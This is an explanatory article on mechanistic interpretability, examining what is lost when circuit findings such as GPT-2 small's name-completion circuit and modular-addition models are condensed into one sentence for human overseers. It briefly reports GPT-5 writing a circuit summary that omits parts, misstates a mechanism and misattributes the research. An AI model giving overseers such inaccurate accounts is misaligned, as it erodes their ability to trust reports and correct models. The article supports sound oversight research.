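# What is lost when a neural-network circuit is summarised in a sentence for a human overseer

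## Circuits, summaries and what can be lost between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside the network. Its best-known product is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. A full account of a circuit can name dozens of components, and it comes with measurements, caveats and a list of things that remain unclear. An overseer is someone who must make a decision about a model, such as whether to release, restrict or investigate it, and who relies on someone else's account of its internals. Overseers usually receive only a sentence or two about a circuit, so how well they decide depends partly on which details those sentences include.

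### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The values it computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Each level of the stack has a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the last word of a sentence, a head can give a large weight to an earlier name and copy information about it forward. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and transforms the information that has arrived there. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also credit MLP layers with much of a model's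 recall of facts.

No component overwrites the work of the others. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, so that at any position

final state = starting values of the token + outputs of the attention heads + outputs of the MLP layers

The network uses its final state to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Treating the final state as a sum of the outputs of the network's parts ignores a rescaling step between layers, but it is accurate enough that researchers can sensibly ask how much each part contributed.

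Individual neurons make poor units for describing a circuit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units inside the network that they treat as each standing for one concept. Features are often found by a second trained model. A feature may not capture everything the network represents about its concept. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several places where the network represents refusal.

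The nodes of a circuit can be attention heads, MLP layers or features, and its edges are the connections along which information flows between them. Some circuits describe how a network handles a whole task, and researchers test those over a dataset. Others describe how the network produced one output for one prompt, but a one-sentence summary can read the same for both kinds.

### Testing whether a part matters

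A component can be active without affecting the answer, so circuit research depends on interventions. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and see what changes. They can replace its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is usually better because zero is an arbitrary value for the network, and later components may rely on the typical value.

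Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with the output that the same component gave on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the question of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
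3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

A patching result is specific to the prompts used and the contrast between them. Both prompts here are in English and about the location of a landmark. Only the landmark differs, so patching finds only components that deal with the landmark. If the patched activations come from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure finds components that keep track of the language. It can't find a component whose activation is the same for both prompts, however much the answer depends on it.

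The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether a part is necessary for the answer. Copying them from the normal run into the altered one tests whether a part is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small logic circuits that these tests can disagree completely, so a researcher who runs only one could miss parts of the circuit. If the output needs both of two parts, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but breaking one has no effect.

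Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices in measuring a circuit's faithfulness in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to intervene on whole components or on single connections. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. When they re-tested known circuits, small changes of method often led to significantly different scores. A faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret unless the method is reported with it.

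### Two gaps on the way to a sentence

Information about a network is selected several times before it reaches the overseer. Researchers experiment on the network, extract a circuit, and write it up as a finding in a paper or an internal report. A person, or increasingly a language model, then reduces the finding to a sentence.

Fidelity to the analysis means that the sentence matches the circuit, graph or data its writer worked from. Anyone who has both can check this by comparing them. Fidelity to the model means that the sentence matches what the network itself does, and checking this takes a new experiment.

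A summary can be faithful to an analysis without being true of the model, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose analysts find that one attention head, left running on its own, reproduces a model's answer. Without ever trying to remove the head, they conclude that it is the source of the answer and that switching it off would stop the behaviour. A summary that repeats this conclusion is faithful to the analysis, but it is wrong about the model if the network has a spare head that the analysts missed. Now suppose a different writer, who knows that spare heads are common, adds "with a backup elsewhere" on a hunch. The addition happens to be true, but nothing in the analysis supports it, so an overseer has no reason to trust the writer's next hunch.

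Something close to the first case has occurred in practice. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) scored one- and two-sentence explanations of a circuit by checking whether they named specific heads, gave the measured attention percentages and mentioned the right names. Sentences written by a language model scored 99 per cent, but removing the circuit's heads reduced the behaviour by only 22 per cent on average. The score measured how well the sentences reproduced the circuit data, so it gave no evidence of how much the model depended on those heads.

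Plausibility is a third property, separate from both kinds of fidelity. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call an explanation plausible when people agree with it, and warn that agreement does not establish what the model relied on. Barez and colleagues worry that interpretability researchers still put more effort into showing that their outputs are understandable than into checking them against the mechanism, and that this imbalance rewards persuasive explanations.

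Interpretability claims are often stretched before anyone summarises them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind each. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study, and specialists might dispute its judgements about what verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates" commit an author to. But how a claim reads is what matters for an overseer, because a specialist may know that "this is the circuit for refusal" is shorthand for "intervening here changed refusals on our prompts", while an outsider has no way of knowing that.

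### Six kinds of causal detail

There is no agreed standard for what a complete finding must contain. The six items below are a working checklist for comparing cases, with invented examples about a model that completes sentences about landmarks.

| Causal detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Which parts act | "Head 4 in layer 9 copies the city's name to the end of the sentence." |
| How large their effect is | "Removing that head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0." |
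| On which inputs the account holds | "We tested 200 English prompts, all about European landmarks." |
| Which parts back them up or oppose them | "A head in layer 10 can supply the name instead; one in layer 11 pushes against it." |
| How much is unexplained | "A quarter of the logit difference comes from parts we did not identify." |
| What kind of evidence supports it | "We removed the head and measured the change; we did not rely on a correlation." |

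A short sentence nearly always keeps the top row. "Head 4 in layer 9 copies the city's name" leaves out the other five items but looks complete. Several of the gaps that Joshi and colleagues catalogue come from omitting the lower rows. Leaving out the alternatives turns "a circuit" into "the circuit", and leaving out the inputs turns a result for certain prompts into a general one.

The last row concerns kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. If a simple classifier can predict refusals from a model's activations, then the activations contain information about refusal, though the model may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researchers have shown a causal effect on the prompts they tried. Claiming that a particular change would have stopped one particular harmful answer requires still stronger evidence. A summary for an overseer could easily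 reduce any of these three findings to "the model's refusals come from layer 15".

The unexplained part is rarely small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour, and note that few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two scores recur in the cases that follow. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference averaged over a set of prompts, and let S be the parts that an explanation cites. Then

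sufficiency of S = M(everything except S removed) ÷ M(nothing removed)

comprehensiveness of S = 1 − M(S removed) ÷ M(nothing removed)

Sufficiency, which circuit papers often call faithfulness, is how far the cited parts alone account for the behaviour. Comprehensiveness, which some papers call necessity, is how far the behaviour disappears when the cited parts are removed. Removing a part means replacing it with some reference value, so the choices that Miller and colleagues list affect both scores.

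The names come from DeYoung and colleagues, who applied them to words in an input text and used differences in probability instead of ratios. In their version a lower sufficiency score is better, which can mislead readers comparing papers. Circuit papers also differ in how they compute sufficiency. Mahale adds up the separate contributions of the cited heads instead of running only those heads.

Sufficiency in the sense above is also stricter than restoring the answer by patching. In a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching in the neuron's normal activation restores "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head copied. But the neuron isn't sufficient, because if everything else is removed, it doesn't get the input it needs to produce "Prize".

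Now take a network with two parts that can produce an answer. Part A normally produces it, and part B contributes nothing. When A is missing, B takes over, less effectively. The measure is the logit difference in favour of the right answer:

| Condition | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4.0 |
| B removed | 4.0 |
| A removed | 2.8 |
| Both removed | 0 |

Suppose a circuit with two parts, A and B, is summarised as "A causes the answer". With B removed, A still delivers the full 4.0, so the sufficiency of A is 4.0 ÷ 4.0, or 100 per cent. With A removed, 2.8 remains, so its comprehensiveness is 1 − 2.8 ÷ 4.0, or 30 per cent. An overseer who sees only the sufficiency score will think the sentence complete, while one who sees only the comprehensiveness score may wonder whether A matters much. The summary "A causes the answer, and B largely replaces it if A fails" scores 100 per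 cent on both measures because it cites both parts.

The formulas also explain the discrepancy. Removing A is the same as running everything except A, so the comprehensiveness of A always equals 1 minus the sufficiency of the rest of the network (here 1 − 0.7). A low score means that the rest can produce much of the behaviour without A. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related and more general result for a simplified network: how well patching a part restores a behaviour is generally unrelated to how much ablating that part hurts it, and neither limits the other without further assumptions.

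Backups like B also occur in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in language models and found that a later attention layer increased its effect in response. The toy figure of 2.8 is based on their finding that this compensation was about 0.7 of the lost effect. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed all the heads that normally supply a missing name in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

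There is now some doubt about whether such parts really "take over". In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened a key signal instead of deleting it. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay the same until the signal falls to some point, then change abruptly. Most of the parts they tested changed in a straight line from the start. Across four models, 68 of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach showed a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which push against the signal in the normal network and push less as it weakens. The researchers had selected parts whose output affected true-or-false judgements, so the proportion may not carry over to other behaviours, but the finding changes what a summary should say about B.

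Suppose now that A contributes 5.0 in the toy network and B contributes −1.0, which again makes 4.0. If B's contribution rises to 2.8 when A is removed, as before, the comprehensiveness of A is still 30 per cent. Its sufficiency is now 5.0 ÷ 4.0, or 125 per cent, because the output is higher when A acts without B. Ablating A alone therefore cannot show whether B should be described as "a spare" or "a brake".

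### When leaving something out does no harm

Every summary omits things, and an overseer who wanted all six items every time would be asking for the paper. Omission is not in itself a fault. A summary is adequate for a decision if the full finding would have led to the same decision. (Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, develop a formal version of this idea, in which an explanation is worth what it adds to the quality of a decision.)

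The same omission can be harmless to one overseer and mislead another. In the first toy network, B is idle until A fails, and the summary is "A causes the answer". This is adequate for an overseer who wants to know which part to monitor to see when the model is producing that answer in ordinary use, because knowing about B would change nothing. Another overseer regards the answer as dangerous and is considering whether to switch off A and release the model. From the summary alone, this overseer could conclude that switching off A would fix the problem. The full finding shows that 70 per cent of the effect would remain, so a careful overseer who knew this would refuse to release the model on that basis.

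By this standard, even a false sentence can be adequate. If the summary names the wrong head, but the overseer only needs to know whether the behaviour survived a round of retraining, the mistake may not matter. Adequacy is thus separate from either kind of fidelity. It is also hard to judge in practice, because whoever writes the summary often does not know what decision it will be used for. A sentence written to support a release may be used a year later in an investigation, where the investigators need to know about the missing backup.

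## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Most people would continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, does the same. Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. John is the subject, and his name appears twice in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. They built prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". These figures compare only the two names. The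 right name's probability averaged 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model in a separate run.

### How the 26 heads work together

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues put 26 of them in the circuit and sorted those 26 into seven classes. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

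| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by another route, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that record to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
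| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last word, look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at "Mary" and push against it |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names, but matter chiefly when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes only what a component sends along chosen connections. They found the name movers first, because these had the largest direct effect on the right name's logit. A separate test confirmed that the name movers copy names. Given a name to attend to, each of the three put that name among its top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

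The name movers attend to "Mary" because of the four S-inhibition heads, which send them two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from sentences in which both signals pointed to the other name. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now ranked "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had ranked "Mary" above "John". Reversing only the position signal also changed the answer to "John", with a logit difference of −0.99.

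Removing the three name movers, by contrast, causes only the 5 per cent drop mentioned earlier. When the researchers repeated their search without those heads, other heads had become the main contributors. They classed eight of these as backups, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and makes the model less likely to predict that name.

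Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes sharply increase the training loss. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads oppose the correct name less, and 10.7 even starts to favour it. Some of the apparent recovery therefore comes from this reduced opposition. Ahmad and colleagues found similar counterweights in other models. Following later work on this circuit, they describe 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which would have less to suppress once the main copying stops.

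The 26-head circuit keeps 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when the other attention heads are replaced by averages. A smaller version with 13 heads, none of them backup or negative heads, does better on this test. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differs by 0.46. The smaller circuit's weakness appears only when the researchers remove the same heads from both it and the model, because the model then performs much better than the circuit. The 26-head circuit passes most of these removal tests, but the researchers deliberately searched for and found sets of heads whose removal left its logit difference up to 3.09 away from the model's, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

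Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Removing any one of them after the first does little harm, but the model can't do the task if all of these later layers are removed together.

### What one sentence leaves out

A typical summary of this circuit would be "GPT-2 small finds the name that appears twice, suppresses it and copies the other one." This is a fair description of the rule, but it includes only part of one of the six kinds of causal detail.

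| Causal detail | Full finding | In the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts act | 26 heads in seven classes | Three steps, with no parts named |
| How large their effect is | Redirecting four S-inhibition heads reverses the answer; removing three name movers costs 5% | Absent |
| On which inputs it holds | 15 templates with two names, one of them repeated | Absent, so the rule sounds general |
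| Backups and opponents | Eight backup heads and two negative heads | Absent |
| How much is unexplained | 13% of the logit difference, the MLP layers, and why the S-inhibition heads look where they do | Absent |
| Kind of evidence | Path patching, and ablation with averages | Absent |

A summary without effect sizes could easily mislead an overseer who wanted to stop this behaviour. "Copies the other one" suggests intervening on the copying heads, but removing them does almost nothing. The experiments suggest intervening on the heads one step earlier.

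Language models that summarise the circuit can also introduce errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by OpenAI's GPT-5, whose overview lists three main pieces and omits the backups and the negative heads. GPT-5 wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit at the final position. In the original account, they redirect the name movers' attention, an effect that would disappear if the name movers were removed, whereas suppression of the logit would continue. GPT-5 also attributed the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. A reader without the original paper would have no reason to doubt either statement.

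### A thesis that automated the sentence

Mahale, in the MSc thesis work from which the earlier 99 and 22 per cent came, tried to produce such sentences automatically and measure how faithful they were. The procedure had four steps:

1. Write 50 prompts from 25 pairs of names and two templates, both with the indirect object first.
2. Make a corrupted version of each by swapping the names. The average logit difference changes from 3.36 to −3.53.
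3. Patch each head in turn and measure how much of the gap between the two runs it restores. The top six heads were 9.9 (17.4 per cent), 8.10 (12.3), 7.3 (10.3), 10.6 (8.9), 9.6 (6.3) and 10.0 (6.2), which add up to 61.4 per cent.
4. Give a language model the names of the heads, their attention percentages and GPT-2's confidence, and ask for one or two sentences.

For the prompt about Mary, John and the drink, the language model wrote that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because head 9.9 gives Mary 66.5 per cent of its attention and John only 7.0 per cent. This explanation includes only one of the six heads. It omits the two S-inhibition heads, which have the second and third largest effects, although heads of that class make 9.9 attend to Mary. The percentage is also a poor choice because it measures the head's attention, while its causal effect was 17.4 per cent of the gap. Someone who reads "because"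 followed by "66.5 per cent" will probably take the number for a share of the cause.

Fixed templates scored 60 per cent for quality, against 99 for these sentences, because the templates left out the attention percentages and the subject's name, which are two of the score's five parts. Two other parts are the prediction and the indirect object, which are the same word when GPT-2 is right, so "Mary" gets both points. A false causal claim does not lower the score. For example, "Head 9.9 gives Mary 66.5 per cent of its attention and John 7.0 per cent, so without it the model would answer John" would get full marks, although everything known about the backup heads suggests that it is false.

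The comprehensiveness score is more informative. A score of 22 per cent means that 78 per cent of the logit difference remained after Mahale removed all six heads:

0.78 × 3.36 ≈ 2.6

A logit difference of 3.36 makes "Mary" about 29 times as likely as "John", and 2.6 still makes it about 14 times as likely. So the model still chooses "Mary" without any of the heads in the explanation. The score's standard deviation across prompts was 17.3 points, but even a prompt two standard deviations above the average would keep a logit difference of about 1.5. Mahale recommends reporting comprehensiveness alongside each explanation and warns that users could otherwise become overconfident.

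### Checking the scores

Mahale combined sufficiency and comprehensiveness into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The circuit scored 36.0, compared with 20.6 for heads chosen by their attention patterns, which the thesis presents as a 75 per cent improvement. But six heads chosen at random scored 35.6. Removing those six heads also did more damage than removing the circuit, with a comprehensiveness of 28.8 per cent compared with 22 per cent for the circuit.

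This doesn't show that circuits are no better than chance, because Mahale doesn't report how many random sets were compared, and a random set might include an early head on which much of the network depends. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found the opposite across several tasks and models, where removing the components that recur in a task's circuits hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. Those circuits had a different weakness, since they consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Still, in Mahale's figures, the circuit's entire advantage over random heads comes from its sufficiency score of 100 per cent.

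That score is hard to reconcile with the 61.4 per cent. A likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. The 61.4 per cent is a share of the whole distance from the corrupted run to the normal one, 3.36 + 3.53 = 6.89, so it corresponds to about 4.2 logits. Sufficiency divides by the normal logit difference alone, and 4.2 ÷ 3.36 is about 126 per cent. A cap of 100 per cent in the code would explain both the score and its standard deviation of exactly zero across the 50 prompts. This is a reconstruction, because Mahale mentions no cap and does not define the "contribution" in the formula.

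Adding up the heads' effects is questionable in any case. Heads 7.3 and 8.10 work largely by affecting name movers such as 9.9, so patching one of them and then 9.9 partly counts the same effect twice. Mahale never ran the six heads on their own, and the "100 per cent" is not a substitute for that test.

### Changing the prompt

The rule in the one-sentence summary implies that the model should have no name left to output if "Mary" also appears twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting short sentences such as "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink.

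| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The first two columns of figures are logit differences. The model gets worse when "Mary" is repeated, but it still gives "Mary" the higher logit about 89 per cent of the time when the name appears twice. The circuit hardly gets worse, although the rule it supposedly implements should fail.

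Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but no equivalent path from a second "Mary". Isolating the circuit cuts every path outside it. These heads then receive information only about "John", so the circuit always suppresses the right name. In the full model they receive information about both repeated names, and head 8.6, for instance, divides its attention about equally between the two.

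Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. These circuits recovered 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference, respectively. The list of heads held up well on these prompts but the rule about duplicates did not, so a summary that gives only the rule leaves out the more robust part of the finding.

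A circuit found for one version of a task may not work on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used an automatic method to find separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as prompts with a third person or with single letters instead of names. They then tested each circuit on the other variants. Of the seven pairs of name-completion variants in GPT-2 small, six transferred in only one direction and one in neither. Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions.

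These results conflict less with those of Nainani and colleagues than they seem to. Adding "Mary was happy" is a mild change, and the 2024 search started from the known circuit, which makes reuse easier to find. But Rai and colleagues show why a good score on one dataset is weak evidence for a single mechanism. They mixed arithmetic problems with a task about which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on one task alone were nearly useless on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit contained two mechanisms, which could not be inferred from its score.

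### How far the 87 per cent can move

The 87 per cent belongs to one particular test. Wang and colleagues removed whole heads outside the circuit, did so separately at each word position, and used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues re-ran the test with other reasonable settings:

- Removing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With separate word positions, which is the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median rose well above 100 per cent.
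- Taking replacement values from individual sentences instead of averages lowered it, at least when they removed whole heads.
- Removing components at every position also lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than averaging the logit differences first.

Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs greatly from it on many individual prompts, so an overseer investigating one output would learn little from the 87 per cent figure.

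The replacement value also changes what the circuit has to explain. The averages come from sentences with the same grammar and different names, so they preserve the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small picks between names, given that it is about to output one. Replacing the other components with zeros would remove that information, and the circuit would have to supply it. The easy paraphrase "This circuit explains 87 per cent of how the model finishes the sentence" would misstate the result.

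Other studies show the same sensitivity to the choice of replacement value. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads outperforms the intact model on one kind of prompt by about 11 per cent with one replacement value and about 42 per cent with another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which replacing neurons with zeros led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing them with values from other inputs.

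### More than one circuit

Even with a fixed method, a behaviour may have more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation of how it computes a simple logical function, and they found several valid ones. It also lists well-known papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one.

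Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on name completion. They searched for a subnetwork that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first subnetwork's connections. Both subnetworks ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections in the two. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in all the resulting subnetworks.

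The smallest subnetwork that Chen and colleagues report has three connections and is right 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which in the original account lower the score of the right answer. The subnetwork plausibly succeeds because nothing in it directs the head's attention, so the head probably attends evenly across the prompt and lowers the score of every name. "John" appears twice, so its score falls further than that of the right answer, which appears once.

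If that is right, the three connections solve the task in a way that has little to do with how the full model normally solves it. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative subnetworks are active in ordinary operation rather than idle backups, but their experiments show only that each subnetwork can do the task alone. A search over tens of thousands of connections can find a combination that works even if the model doesn't rely on it.

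A circuit can be easy to read and accurate on the prompts used to extract it, yet work differently from the full model. This happened with weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most weights at zero so that their circuits are small and readable. In a simplified name task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every prompt used to extract the circuit paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Many extraction runs returned exactly that circuit. It fails almost completely when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts, so it must have been doing something else.

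How serious non-uniqueness is depends partly on the level of description. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer from one prompt to another when its activations are swapped in. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two. In each of those five models, only one pair of heads out of more than 10,000 was enough. So by this test, the smallest set of heads can be unique within a model and still not carry over to a retrained copy.

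More reassuringly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) proposes that circuits with different structures may implement the same computation. If so, the differences might disappear in a summary. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a follow-up to the thesis, Mahale (2026) tested something close to this by running automatic circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement for an overseer about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components are involved. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common located it in late layers.

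Much of that disagreement comes from differences in the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the part of each statement about layers, the statements still differed 27 per cent of the time. Statements about random circuits of equal size differed 38 per cent of the time, so the discovered circuits do carry information. It is doubtful that they all describe one mechanism, because their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. An overseer who receives one such statement would benefit from asking whether a second analyst had reached the same one.

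### Predictions from a partial account

A partial circuit can still be useful. Chen and colleagues regard discovered circuits as causally meaningful, and object only to treating any one of them as the sole mechanism. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict a failure before Nainani and colleagues studied it in detail. If the model relies on detecting duplicate names, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence with a second "Mary" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence contained a third "John" instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

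The one-sentence summary is enough to predict the direction of this effect, but it gets the size wrong, since a model that followed the rule literally would have to guess between the two names. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these failures without the circuit, with enough effort. But the sentence would still have helped an overseer choose which prompts to test.

Narrower claims can hold up even better. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven newer language models, of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. A typical claim states that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, carries the answer in more than a given share of swaps. It specifies the test, the threshold and the model, but leaves open whether other sets would also work.

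A short summary can include some of this detail. The machine-written explanations in Mahale's thesis work averaged 47 words, and the following summary has 43: "In short sentences with two names, one of them repeated, GPT-2 small mostly picks the other name, but makes more mistakes if that name also appears twice. Removing the three heads that normally copy the answer barely changes it, because other heads compensate."

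## Small arithmetic models, where an explanation can be tested by proof

The evidence about name completion comes from samples of prompts, because nobody can run GPT-2 small on every sentence with two names. Some arithmetic models have so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all. In modular addition, the count starts again from zero at a fixed number P, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with P = 113, which has only 12,769 possible questions. They used 30 per cent of these for training, and the network learned to answer nearly all the others.

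Their one-line account is that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this account to illustrate how a network can learn a principle, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

### Adding by rotation

Give each number a an angle wa, where w = 360° × k ÷ P. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers wind round the circle before they repeat. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two standard identities:

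cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a clock with P = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°. To add 9 and 5:

1. 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.
3. The sine of the sum is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.
4. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is the position of 2.

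The network then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). Here 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With P = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours would score only slightly less, 0.998. The trained network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

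The evidence for this account is strong. The five-frequency formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the logits, the predictions improved. When they instead deleted the ten directions that carry the five frequencies out of the MLP layer, the network did worse than uniform guessing. So the cited parts are both sufficient and necessary, unlike the six heads in Mahale's explanations of name completion. But the one-line version leaves out the frequencies, the 79 of the 512 MLP neurons that a single-frequency formula fits less well, and how the MLP layer carries out the multiplication.

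### One sentence, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer with P = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. Both placed the numbers on circles and solved the task, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds computed the answer differently.

The network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock. The one with constant attention used what they call the pizza, which averages the two points and so works inside the circle:

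average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average of 9 and 5 lies at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is 60° again, so the answer is 2. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The average of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although that sum is 4 and the other is 2. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

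clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

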